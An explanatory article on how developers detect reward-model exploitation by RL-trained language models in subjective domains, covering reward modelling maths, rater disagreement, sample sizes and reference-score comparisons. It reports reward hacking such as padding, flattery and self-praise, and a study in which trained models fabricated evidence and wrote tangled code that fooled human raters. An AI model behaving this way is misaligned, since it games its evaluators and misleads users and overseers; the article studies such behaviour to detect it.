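# Detecting reward-model exploitation by trained policies in subjective domains

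## What it means to exploit a reward model

Developers often train a language model, called the policy, using scores from a second model, called the reward model, that has learned to judge quality. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as fiction, humour, or advice on how to word a difficult letter. However, scores can rise without any improvement in the writing if the policy drifts towards something the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the reward model.

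### From preferences to a score

Most reward models start from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then need to turn thousands of such choices into a number for each answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual method from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing the strengths as $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$ turns this into a formula about scores:

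$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number $r$ for each answer, and train the whole model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. This loss is 0.31 when the winner scores one point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores one point below, so training raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores.

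Only the gaps between scores matter. A gap of 2.0 points always predicts that people would pick the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and adding 100 points to every answer's score changes no prediction. The fitting procedure also has no access to people's reasons, so if longer answers won more often in the data, length will tend to raise the score, whether people chose those answers for their length or for what the extra sentences contained.

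Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser changes the policy's weights to make the better-scoring answers more probable, over and over. Left unchecked, this can end in repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. Most developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score:

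$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base model, which is the policy before this round of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the base model's. Developers estimate the divergence by sampling text from the policy and comparing the log-probabilities the two models assign to that text. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and a divergence of 8, the penalty is 0.8 points.

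The penalty limits how far the policy moves and is indifferent to the direction. A shift towards better plots and a shift towards padding cost the same if the base model finds them equally improbable. Still, distance matters. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a penalty for leaving the base model's behaviour can put a floor under the change in true quality, and that the penalty has to be heavier the more weakly score and quality correlate to begin with. (Their theory favours a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, over KL.)

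### Judges and rubrics

Developers can prompt an existing language model to act as the reward model instead of fitting a network to human choices. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, in which the judge must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and several other qualities, without letting length influence the verdict. The instruction about length suggests that length does influence such judges. This approach is attractive because a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

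Rubric graders break the verdict into pieces. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model checks them one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of adding up the results:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Each $w_k$ is the weight of a criterion, negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. For example, an invented rubric for a short story checks whether the opening prepares the ending (weight 5), whether the two speakers sound different (weight 3), and whether the story contains stock phrases (weight −2). If the judge accepts the first, rejects the second and finds no stock phrases, the score is (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly accepts the second as well,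 the score rises to 1.0 with no change to the story. A rubric can also go wrong by leaving out a criterion, as this one does by not checking whether the story is dull.

### Splitting the score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

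Noise varies at random between judgements and averages out over many answers. Bias is the remaining systematic difference between the score and the quality, including both the judge's errors and anything the judge's instructions omit. An earlier paper, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), similarly splits a fitted reward model's score into an underlying reward and a bias tied to some feature such as length.

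During training, a policy can keep exploiting a bias in the reward model for as long as doing so raises its score, but it gains nothing lasting from random noise. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. A cheap, consistent AI judge may therefore be easier to exploit than human raters.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a policy trains on short stories until its average score has risen by 2.0 points. Of these, 0.5 come from better stories and 1.5 from a habit the reward model overrates. Suppose also that real readers choose between an old story and a new one by quality alone, following the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model predicts that they will pick the new story 88% of the time. They actually pick it 62% of the time. Other splits of the same 2.0 points give other results:

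| | Change in quality | Change in bias | Change in score | Readers who pick the new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine gain | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 88% |
| Mixed gain | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 62% |
| Pure exploitation | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 50% |
| Pure exploitation, with worse stories | −0.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 | 38% |

The training score (the score from the reward model in use) follows the same curve in all four rows. Testing on new prompts does not distinguish the rows either. As Lambert points out, this is different from overfitting, where a model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones of the same task. An exploiting policy becomes better at earning the score on both old and new prompts, but the score only approximates what people wanted.

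### How much bias counts as exploitation

Researchers disagree about whether the mixed row is reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' definition excludes it, because they require expected bias to rise while expected quality stays flat or falls. Laidlaw and colleagues say hacking has occurred when optimising the score leaves true quality below that of the base model, provided the score correlated with quality on the base model's own outputs. Without that correlation, the scorer was useless from the start, and bad results from it would not normally be called hacking. They want a threshold because, although nonsense is an obvious failure, a policy whose outputs are merely passable has not clearly hacked the scorer.

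These two definitions can classify the same run differently. Suppose quality rises by 0.9 in the first half of training and falls by 0.4 in the second, while bias climbs throughout. The net change in quality is again +0.5. Wang and colleagues' definition covers the second half, where quality is falling. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers neither half, because the stories never become worse than the base model's.

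A looser definition counts any part of a rise that comes from bias. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes close to this definition, describing reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. That description doesn't depend on whether overall quality rises or falls, so it can apply to the 1.5 points that come from bias in a 2.0-point rise. The looser definition also fits what happens in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues start from the observation that real improvement and exploitation happen together as the training score rises. Under the strict definition, a run that gained 0.1 points from quality and 1.9 from bias would not count as exploitation.

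The looser definition therefore seems better for deciding whether to keep a trained model. It defines exploitation as a rise in the training score that comes from the reward model's errors or omissions, and a genuine gain as an improvement that the people whose judgement serves as the standard would recognise. Almost every run will contain some exploitation under this definition, so a proportion (75% in the invented case) is more useful than a yes or no.

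*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a score unhackable if raising it can never lower true quality. The paper shows that this is a very strong condition, so there is little hope of avoiding exploitation by building a perfect scorer. Laidlaw and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a score meets the condition only if it equals the true reward up to scaling.

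### What makes matters of taste harder

The exploits that turn up in training runs are mostly unglamorous:

- Length: answers grow because longer ones score higher.
- Flattery: the policy agrees with users or compliments them.
- Self-praise: the answer asserts its own merits. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe creative-writing models that append long explanations of how well the text meets the request, even when it does not.
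- Formatting: headings, bullet points and bold type spread to answers that do not need them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes most of these as surface features that correlate with high scores without causing success at the task. That description works well for a question with a known answer but less well for a story.

Exploitation is hard to identify in subjective domains partly because there are no reference answers to check against. Jia and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from mathematics and code, through question answering with looser answers, to creative writing and open dialogue. Lambert illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chat models. An investigator can look up who the president of the United States is but not which poem is better, and so can't directly measure the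 "true quality" in the formula. Wang, Hao and colleagues addressed this by planting known biases in a judge. Others compare the training score with a more trusted one, which often stalls or falls while the training score keeps rising.

Readers also differ in what they prefer. Suppose 60% of raters choose ornate prose over plain and 40% choose the opposite. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives ornate prose about 0.4 points more, regardless of who is reading, and the policy will tend to become ornate. This improves the writing for 60% of readers but makes it worse for the rest, and to them a rising score with worsening prose looks exactly like exploitation. The reward model's bias can't be defined as a single term until someone decides whose judgment of quality to measure it against.

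Style can also be part of what people are asking for in these domains. To subtract the effect of length from a score, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* assumes that the difference in quality between two answers does not, on average, depend on length. This may be a tolerable approximation for factual answers, but it is doubtful for fiction, where some scenes need to be long and most jokes need to be short. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer in training but which still rose ten places on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Lambert thinks the extra length actually helped the voters. Perhaps it did, but Lambert also notes that long answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people judging quickly, and a developer may not want to use hurried votes as the standard.

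The literature uses "open-ended" loosely, for questions of fact as well as questions of taste. Good medical advice can take many forms, but a wrong dose is an error in any of them. A single rubric may include both kinds of question. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator planning an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It requires exactly five artifacts, which anyone can count, and a response that conveys intrigue and mystery, which is a matter of taste.

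Much of the controlled evidence on exploitation comes from factual domains. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical and science questions, and Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments used health questions and instruction-following tasks. Applying these findings to humour or fiction is an extrapolation, though sometimes a reasonable one. For example, a judge that credits an answer with a claim it never made could just as easily credit a story with foreshadowing it doesn't contain. But a stronger judge can catch a wrong dose because it knows more medicine, and it is much less clear what a judge would need to know to recognise that a joke isn't funny.

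## Choosing a reference for quality when people disagree

To check a training run, the developer first decides whose opinion of the writing counts. This could be the opinion of typical readers, experts, the user at the time, or the same user after some reflection. These opinions can differ so sharply that the choice determines the result of the check. The developer then needs a reference score, which comes from a source that is more trusted than the reward model and kept out of training.

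### Whose judgement counts

Experts and general readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three chat models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written passage from pairs of one human and one AI text, without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, they won about 27% of the experts' choices and 57% of the general readers'. (The paper reports odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. These divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so they are the square of the ordinary odds.)

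Training that moved a policy from the first kind of prose to the second would therefore improve its writing for general readers and worsen it for experts. Clichés explain part of this difference. The experts, unlike the general readers, marked down passages that an AI detector scored as machine-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. But both groups preferred the AI passages after the team fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. Experts chose them 58% of the time, and general readers 70%.

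Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste rather than noise in the general readers' choices. They took five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, measured 17 features of each story, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave weight to thematic development, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone. However, each dataset drew on only one kind of reader, so the difference between expert and lay readers is confounded with the difference between the texts they read.

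A single user's judgment can also change. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants on feedback from a simulated customer. One assistant got feedback straight after the conversation, and the other after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the stated need. Then 200 people used one assistant or the other, rated it from 1 to 5, found out whether they had bought the right thing, and rated it again.

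| | Rating at the time | Rating in hindsight | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained on hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly distinguish the two assistants, although one had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Those claims can be checked against a specification sheet, unlike advice on how to word an apology. Still, there is some evidence of the same pattern in personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looked for exchanges in which the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the user kept asking it what to do. These conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. But ratings were substantially lower where users showed signs, such as regret,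 of having acted against their own values. The potential for distortion was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% on software.

For advice, the user's judgement on reflection seems the best standard, because people ask for advice in order to act on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues against relying on one-off judgements when the consequences arrive later. The choice is less clear for fiction. General readers are a sensible standard for a storytelling app, and experts for a tool for professional novelists. It is an open question whether a reader's opinion the next morning should override their enjoyment the night before.

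### Fixing the choice in advance

A developer who sees the results before choosing a standard can usually find one by which the run succeeded. Even if training changed nothing, four independent comparisons at the 5% significance level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. The problem is worse when readers really disagree, because more data will not remove the disagreement. A developer could have reported either a clear success or a clear failure for prompted AI prose, depending on which of Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers it used as the reference.

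The wording of the question also needs to be set in advance, because it can affect the result. The same general readers who preferred the AI passages for writing quality had no significant preference when asked which passage better matched the author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis (filed them publicly beforehand) and listed their later departures from the plan. A developer can do the same privately by writing down who the readers are, what they will be asked, which comparison is the main one, and how large a difference would matter.

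Measuring a second group is still useful. If general readers are the chosen standard and experts dislike the new stories, the developer learns that the new stories are worse for experts. But that alone isn't evidence of exploitation, because general readers may still prefer them.

### Agreement between raters and the ceiling it sets

Even within one group people disagree, and this limits how well any judge can do. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is kappa:

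$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often raters choose each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a kappa of 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers when they compared the writing quality of prompted AI and human passages. The experts chose the human passage about 73% of the time, so two of them would match by chance in roughly 61% of cases ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). A kappa of 0.41 means they actually matched in about 77%. General readers matched in about 55%, compared with 51% expected by chance.

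Now suppose that 70% of readers prefer story A to story B. A perfect judge of readers' taste picks A, and still disagrees with 30% of them. Two readers chosen at random agree only 58% of the time. The best possible judge can therefore match a single rater more often than another rater does, but well short of always. If two raters agree with probability $a$, the most that any judge can achieve against a single rater is

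$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

This gives about 66% for the general readers and 87% for the experts. An 80% match rate with individual general readers on such passages would be implausibly high, and the developer should look for a mistake, such as test labels that leaked into the model's training data.

Combining raters raises the ceiling on agreement. If 66% of readers prefer A, a majority vote of 19 readers (the number who judged each pair of prompted passages) favors A about 93% of the time. The majority label is far more stable than one person's choice, but it doesn't show that a third of readers preferred B.

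### How well models predict people's preferences

The largest test of this kind for stories is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users answer the same writing prompt and vote on the results. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

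Reward models trained on 43,827 of these pairs picked the winner in 78% of 2,480 test pairs, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. The cleaning mattered, since a small reward model trained without the length balancing levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

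But the 78% on Reddit stories does not carry over well to a policy's outputs. Fein and colleagues generated 64 new AI stories for each of 40 prompts and used their reward model to pick the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the story picked as best only 56.4% of the time. On three of five outside benchmarks, made up largely of AI drafts and edits of them, the reward model scored between 47% and 50%, no better than chance.

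Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used professional screenwriters as their standard. Their storytelling reward model writes an analysis of two story continuations and then chooses one. It agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional Bradley-Terry reward model agreed on 54.1%, although the same type of model scored 78% on LitBench.

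The 68% and the 78% can't be compared directly, because one measures agreement with a few professionals about continuations of a set plot and the other measures agreement with a crowd of forum users about complete stories. The screenwriters' pairs may also have been harder to judge. Li and colleagues caution that their model reflects the preferences of its particular annotators.

An imperfect reward model can still be useful. When Li and colleagues trained a policy with theirs, human annotators preferred the policy's stories to the starting model's in 72.4% of comparisons, with 10.1% tied. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to how a policy trained with it will behave.

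### How many comparisons

Suppose people compare the trained policy's answers with the base model's, and the developer wants to know whether the policy wins more than half the time. A true win rate of 55% is a small gain, equal to a gap of 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The number of independent comparisons needed to tell it from 50% is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 783$$

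The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Larger effects take far fewer comparisons to detect. Detecting a win rate of 62%, like that of the invented policy whose stories improved by 0.5 points, takes about 134.

"Independent" here means that each rating comes from a new prompt and a new rater. Most studies collect several ratings per prompt, and these are correlated because most raters will like the response when the policy happens to do well on a prompt. With $m$ ratings per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Five ratings correlated at 0.3 give a factor of 2.2, so the study needs about 1,720 ratings, spread over about 345 prompts. Adding raters can't make up for a shortage of prompts, because at this correlation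 even an unlimited number of raters per prompt is worth only 3.3 independent ones. The study therefore needs at least 235 prompts.

For a choice between two options, kappa roughly approximates the correlation. At five ratings per prompt, the study would then need about 1,030 ratings from general readers who disagree as much as Chakrabarty and colleagues' did, or about 2,070 from experts who agree as much as theirs did. The expert total is higher because extra experts on the same prompt mostly give the same answers.

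The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 56.4% in LitBench's test of new stories. Fein and colleagues had 10 to 13 people judge each of 40 pairs, for roughly 460 judgements in total. If those were independent, the result would be clearly above 50%. But if judgements of the same pair had a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 66%, so the reward model's choices may have been no better than chance.

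Small studies are even less able to show that nothing improved. A 51% win rate over 200 independent comparisons is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 44% to 58%.

### What each source costs

Human ratings are expensive enough to affect how a study is designed. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. Assuming a comparison takes four minutes, each one by a general reader costs about $1.

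| Source | Cost per comparison | Noise | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers | About $1 | High; two readers may agree little more than chance | Surface polish, length, first impressions |
| Experts | $7.50 | Moderate | The tastes of a small professional group |
| Panel of three models from different families | Under 3 cents | Low; repeated judgements vary little | Preferences that the models share |

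At these prices, 1,720 comparisons would cost about $1,700 from general readers, $12,900 from experts and at most $52 from the panel. Developers can therefore afford to use a panel on every checkpoint but people on only a few. Using several model families removes some of the quirks of any one judge, but model judges can make the same mistakes, and a larger panel doesn't correct those. It makes sense to check the panel against the chosen group of people first, on outputs from the policy under test, and to substitute the panel for people only where the two agree.

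Expert ratings are not always better value. If the standard is what general readers think, expert ratings precisely measure the wrong thing, and collecting more of them won't fix that.

### Making the comparison fair

Raters should not know which text came from the trained policy. Blinding is imperfect because a trained policy often has recognisable habits, such as a repeated cheerful opening, which raters start to spot after seeing many of its answers. Giving each rater only a few pairs helps.

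The order of the two texts should be random, as it was for every comparison in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. A developer can show a model judge each pair in both orders, as Li and colleagues did when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write example analyses for their reward model. They kept an example only if Gemini chose the same story both times and agreed with the screenwriter, which left about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs.

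Length is harder to deal with. If training made the answers longer, matching pairs by length shows whether they would still win at equal length. But matching also discards the two models' most typical outputs and any real benefit of the extra length, so it is sensible to report the win rates for both all pairs and length-matched pairs. A policy that wins 60% of all pairs and 50% of length-matched pairs has probably gained little except length, and the developer has to decide whether the chosen readers benefit from the longer answers.

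### When the raters are fooled

Human raters also have weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit. The best-known experiment on this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), which used two tasks with known answers to compare human approval with correctness. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a short program.

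The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

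Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through a freelance site, and 10 student programmers evaluated 250 questions per task, judging outputs the model produced before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
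|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the tests the raters thought of.

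Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes that, concluding from the code that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The reward models never saw the passage that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy saw only the start of the passage, which the critics estimate was too little to determine the answer in nearly 90% of cases, so it could do little in those cases except guess and argue persuasively.

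The critics then reran the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. The exploitation disappeared, and accuracy rose to over 70%. When they truncated the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or the prompts. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, where they found milder truncation.

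The original team replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They argued that real raters can't check a long document in a few minutes, and that widely used training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They also pointed out that they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people. But the 2024 paper had not mentioned the missing text, and its argument depended on the training being standard.

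The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading models, but it weakens the human measurements less. The raters could read the passage, yet they approved far more wrong answers after the policy was trained than before. Hurried raters' approval rose without any improvement in the work, regardless of how the policy became persuasive.

Stories and jokes have no answer key to check raters' choices against. The nearest equivalent is to have some raters read each text twice and judge without a time limit, then compare their choices with those of raters who judged quickly. If the policy wins 60% of the quick comparisons but only 50% of the slow ones, its advantage depends on raters judging quickly. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 390 independent comparisons in each group.

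## Comparing the training score with an independent score

A developer who has an independent score can track it alongside the training score and see whether the two move together. Much of the evidence on exploitation comes from some version of this comparison. It is easy to run but harder to interpret, because the independent score has errors too.

### Running the comparison

The developer saves a checkpoint, or copy of the policy, at regular intervals, beginning with the base model. Each checkpoint answers the same set of prompts. The training judge and the reference judge grade the same answers, and the developer plots each judge's average score against the training step. If the judges graded different answers, some of the disagreement between their scores would come from differences between the answers.

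The prompts should be unlike the training prompts. A policy that has learned to open every response with a summary will also do so on tasks where a summary doesn't belong, and the reference judge is more likely to mark it down there. However, the reference score can also drop on unfamiliar prompts without exploitation, since a policy trained on short stories may simply get worse at wedding speeches. The training judge's score on the speeches helps to separate the two cases. If both scores fall, the policy has probably just become narrower, but if the training judge's score rises while the reference score falls, exploitation is more likely. A second set of prompts, similar to the training prompts but kept out of training, shows whether the judges also disagree about short stories.

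Two judges rarely use the same scale. One solution is to have each judge compare every checkpoint's answer with the base model's answer to the same prompt, and plot the two win rates. Both curves then start at 50%. Once a win rate passes about 95%, it has little room to grow, so late in a long run it is better to compare checkpoints with each other.

### Reading the two curves

| Training score | Reference score | Likely explanation | Alternative |
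|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | At least some genuine gain | Both judges overrate the same habit |
| Rises | Rises, then levels off | Later gains come mostly from exploitation | The reference can't tell good answers from very good ones |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | Exploitation is making the answers worse | The reference penalises a style that the chosen readers like |
| Jumps | Jumps | The policy fixed a gross fault, such as stories that stop mid-sentence | The policy found a trick that works on both judges |

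The quickest way to choose between the two explanations is to read some answers from just before and just after the sudden jump.

A small drop in the reference score after its peak may be noise, because the highest of several noisy measurements usually has a positive error. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average, and later checkpoints will seem to have declined. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces this problem, as does generating and grading new answers from the apparent peak and the final checkpoint.

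### The original experiments

The comparison became standard after *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how far a policy can push a reward model before quality suffers. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised against a small model and graded the results with the large one. They called the large model's score "gold", which is why many later papers use that word for a reference.

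The team optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite, without any change to the policy's weights. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ sampling the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

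$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early climb and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-$n$ sampling at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

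For example, suppose a reinforcement learning run has invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The gold score peaks at $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations of the gold score. If training continues, the training score keeps rising, but the gain in the gold score shrinks to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at about 55.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, although the team suspected that this result depended on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling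 for the same improvement, so no single value of the divergence marks the start of exploitation for every method.

Their analysis also shows why a widening gap between the curves is weaker evidence than a falling reference. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error specific to that answer, both normally distributed. Choosing answers that score $s$ points above average then improves quality by an average of

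$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the variances are equal, quality rises by one point for every two points of score. The gap keeps widening, but quality never falls. Under the looser definition of exploitation, half of that rise in score counts as exploitation, although it does no damage. A falling gold score therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues think optimisation mostly pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

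These experiments don't measure how the gold model's scores differ from people's judgments. The gold score came from a reward model of the same general kind as those being tested, and the team warned that correlations between reward models might make the results unrepresentative.

### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons held up better, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat training as a selection problem in which the policy has to find good answers using only what $M$ comparisons reveal about them. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, the gain can't exceed

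$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The first term in the brackets limits how much quality a policy can gain by moving a given distance. The second reflects the data: $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution improves only as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, the second term is 5.3, which caps the gain at about 3.3 standard deviations. With 100,000 comparisons, the term is 7.6 and the cap is about 3.9. Ten times as much data raises the cap by only a fifth and justifies increasing the KL budget by only about 2.3. A policy that moves much further can still raise its training score, but the data can't support any more real improvement.

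To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that model are better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The evidence for the square root was stronger for the two larger reward models.

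This result changes when a developer should expect the reference score to peak. A reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons can support only a short run, so the early checkpoints need close attention. Developers still need to measure the reference score, because the formula limits the best possible gain but doesn't describe how quickly quality falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula only by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed policy, without training one. Only 68 of their 1,000 training prompts involved creative writing.

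### Two judges on medical and science prompts

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the two-judge comparison on policies during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the policy answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded these answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for training.

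Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

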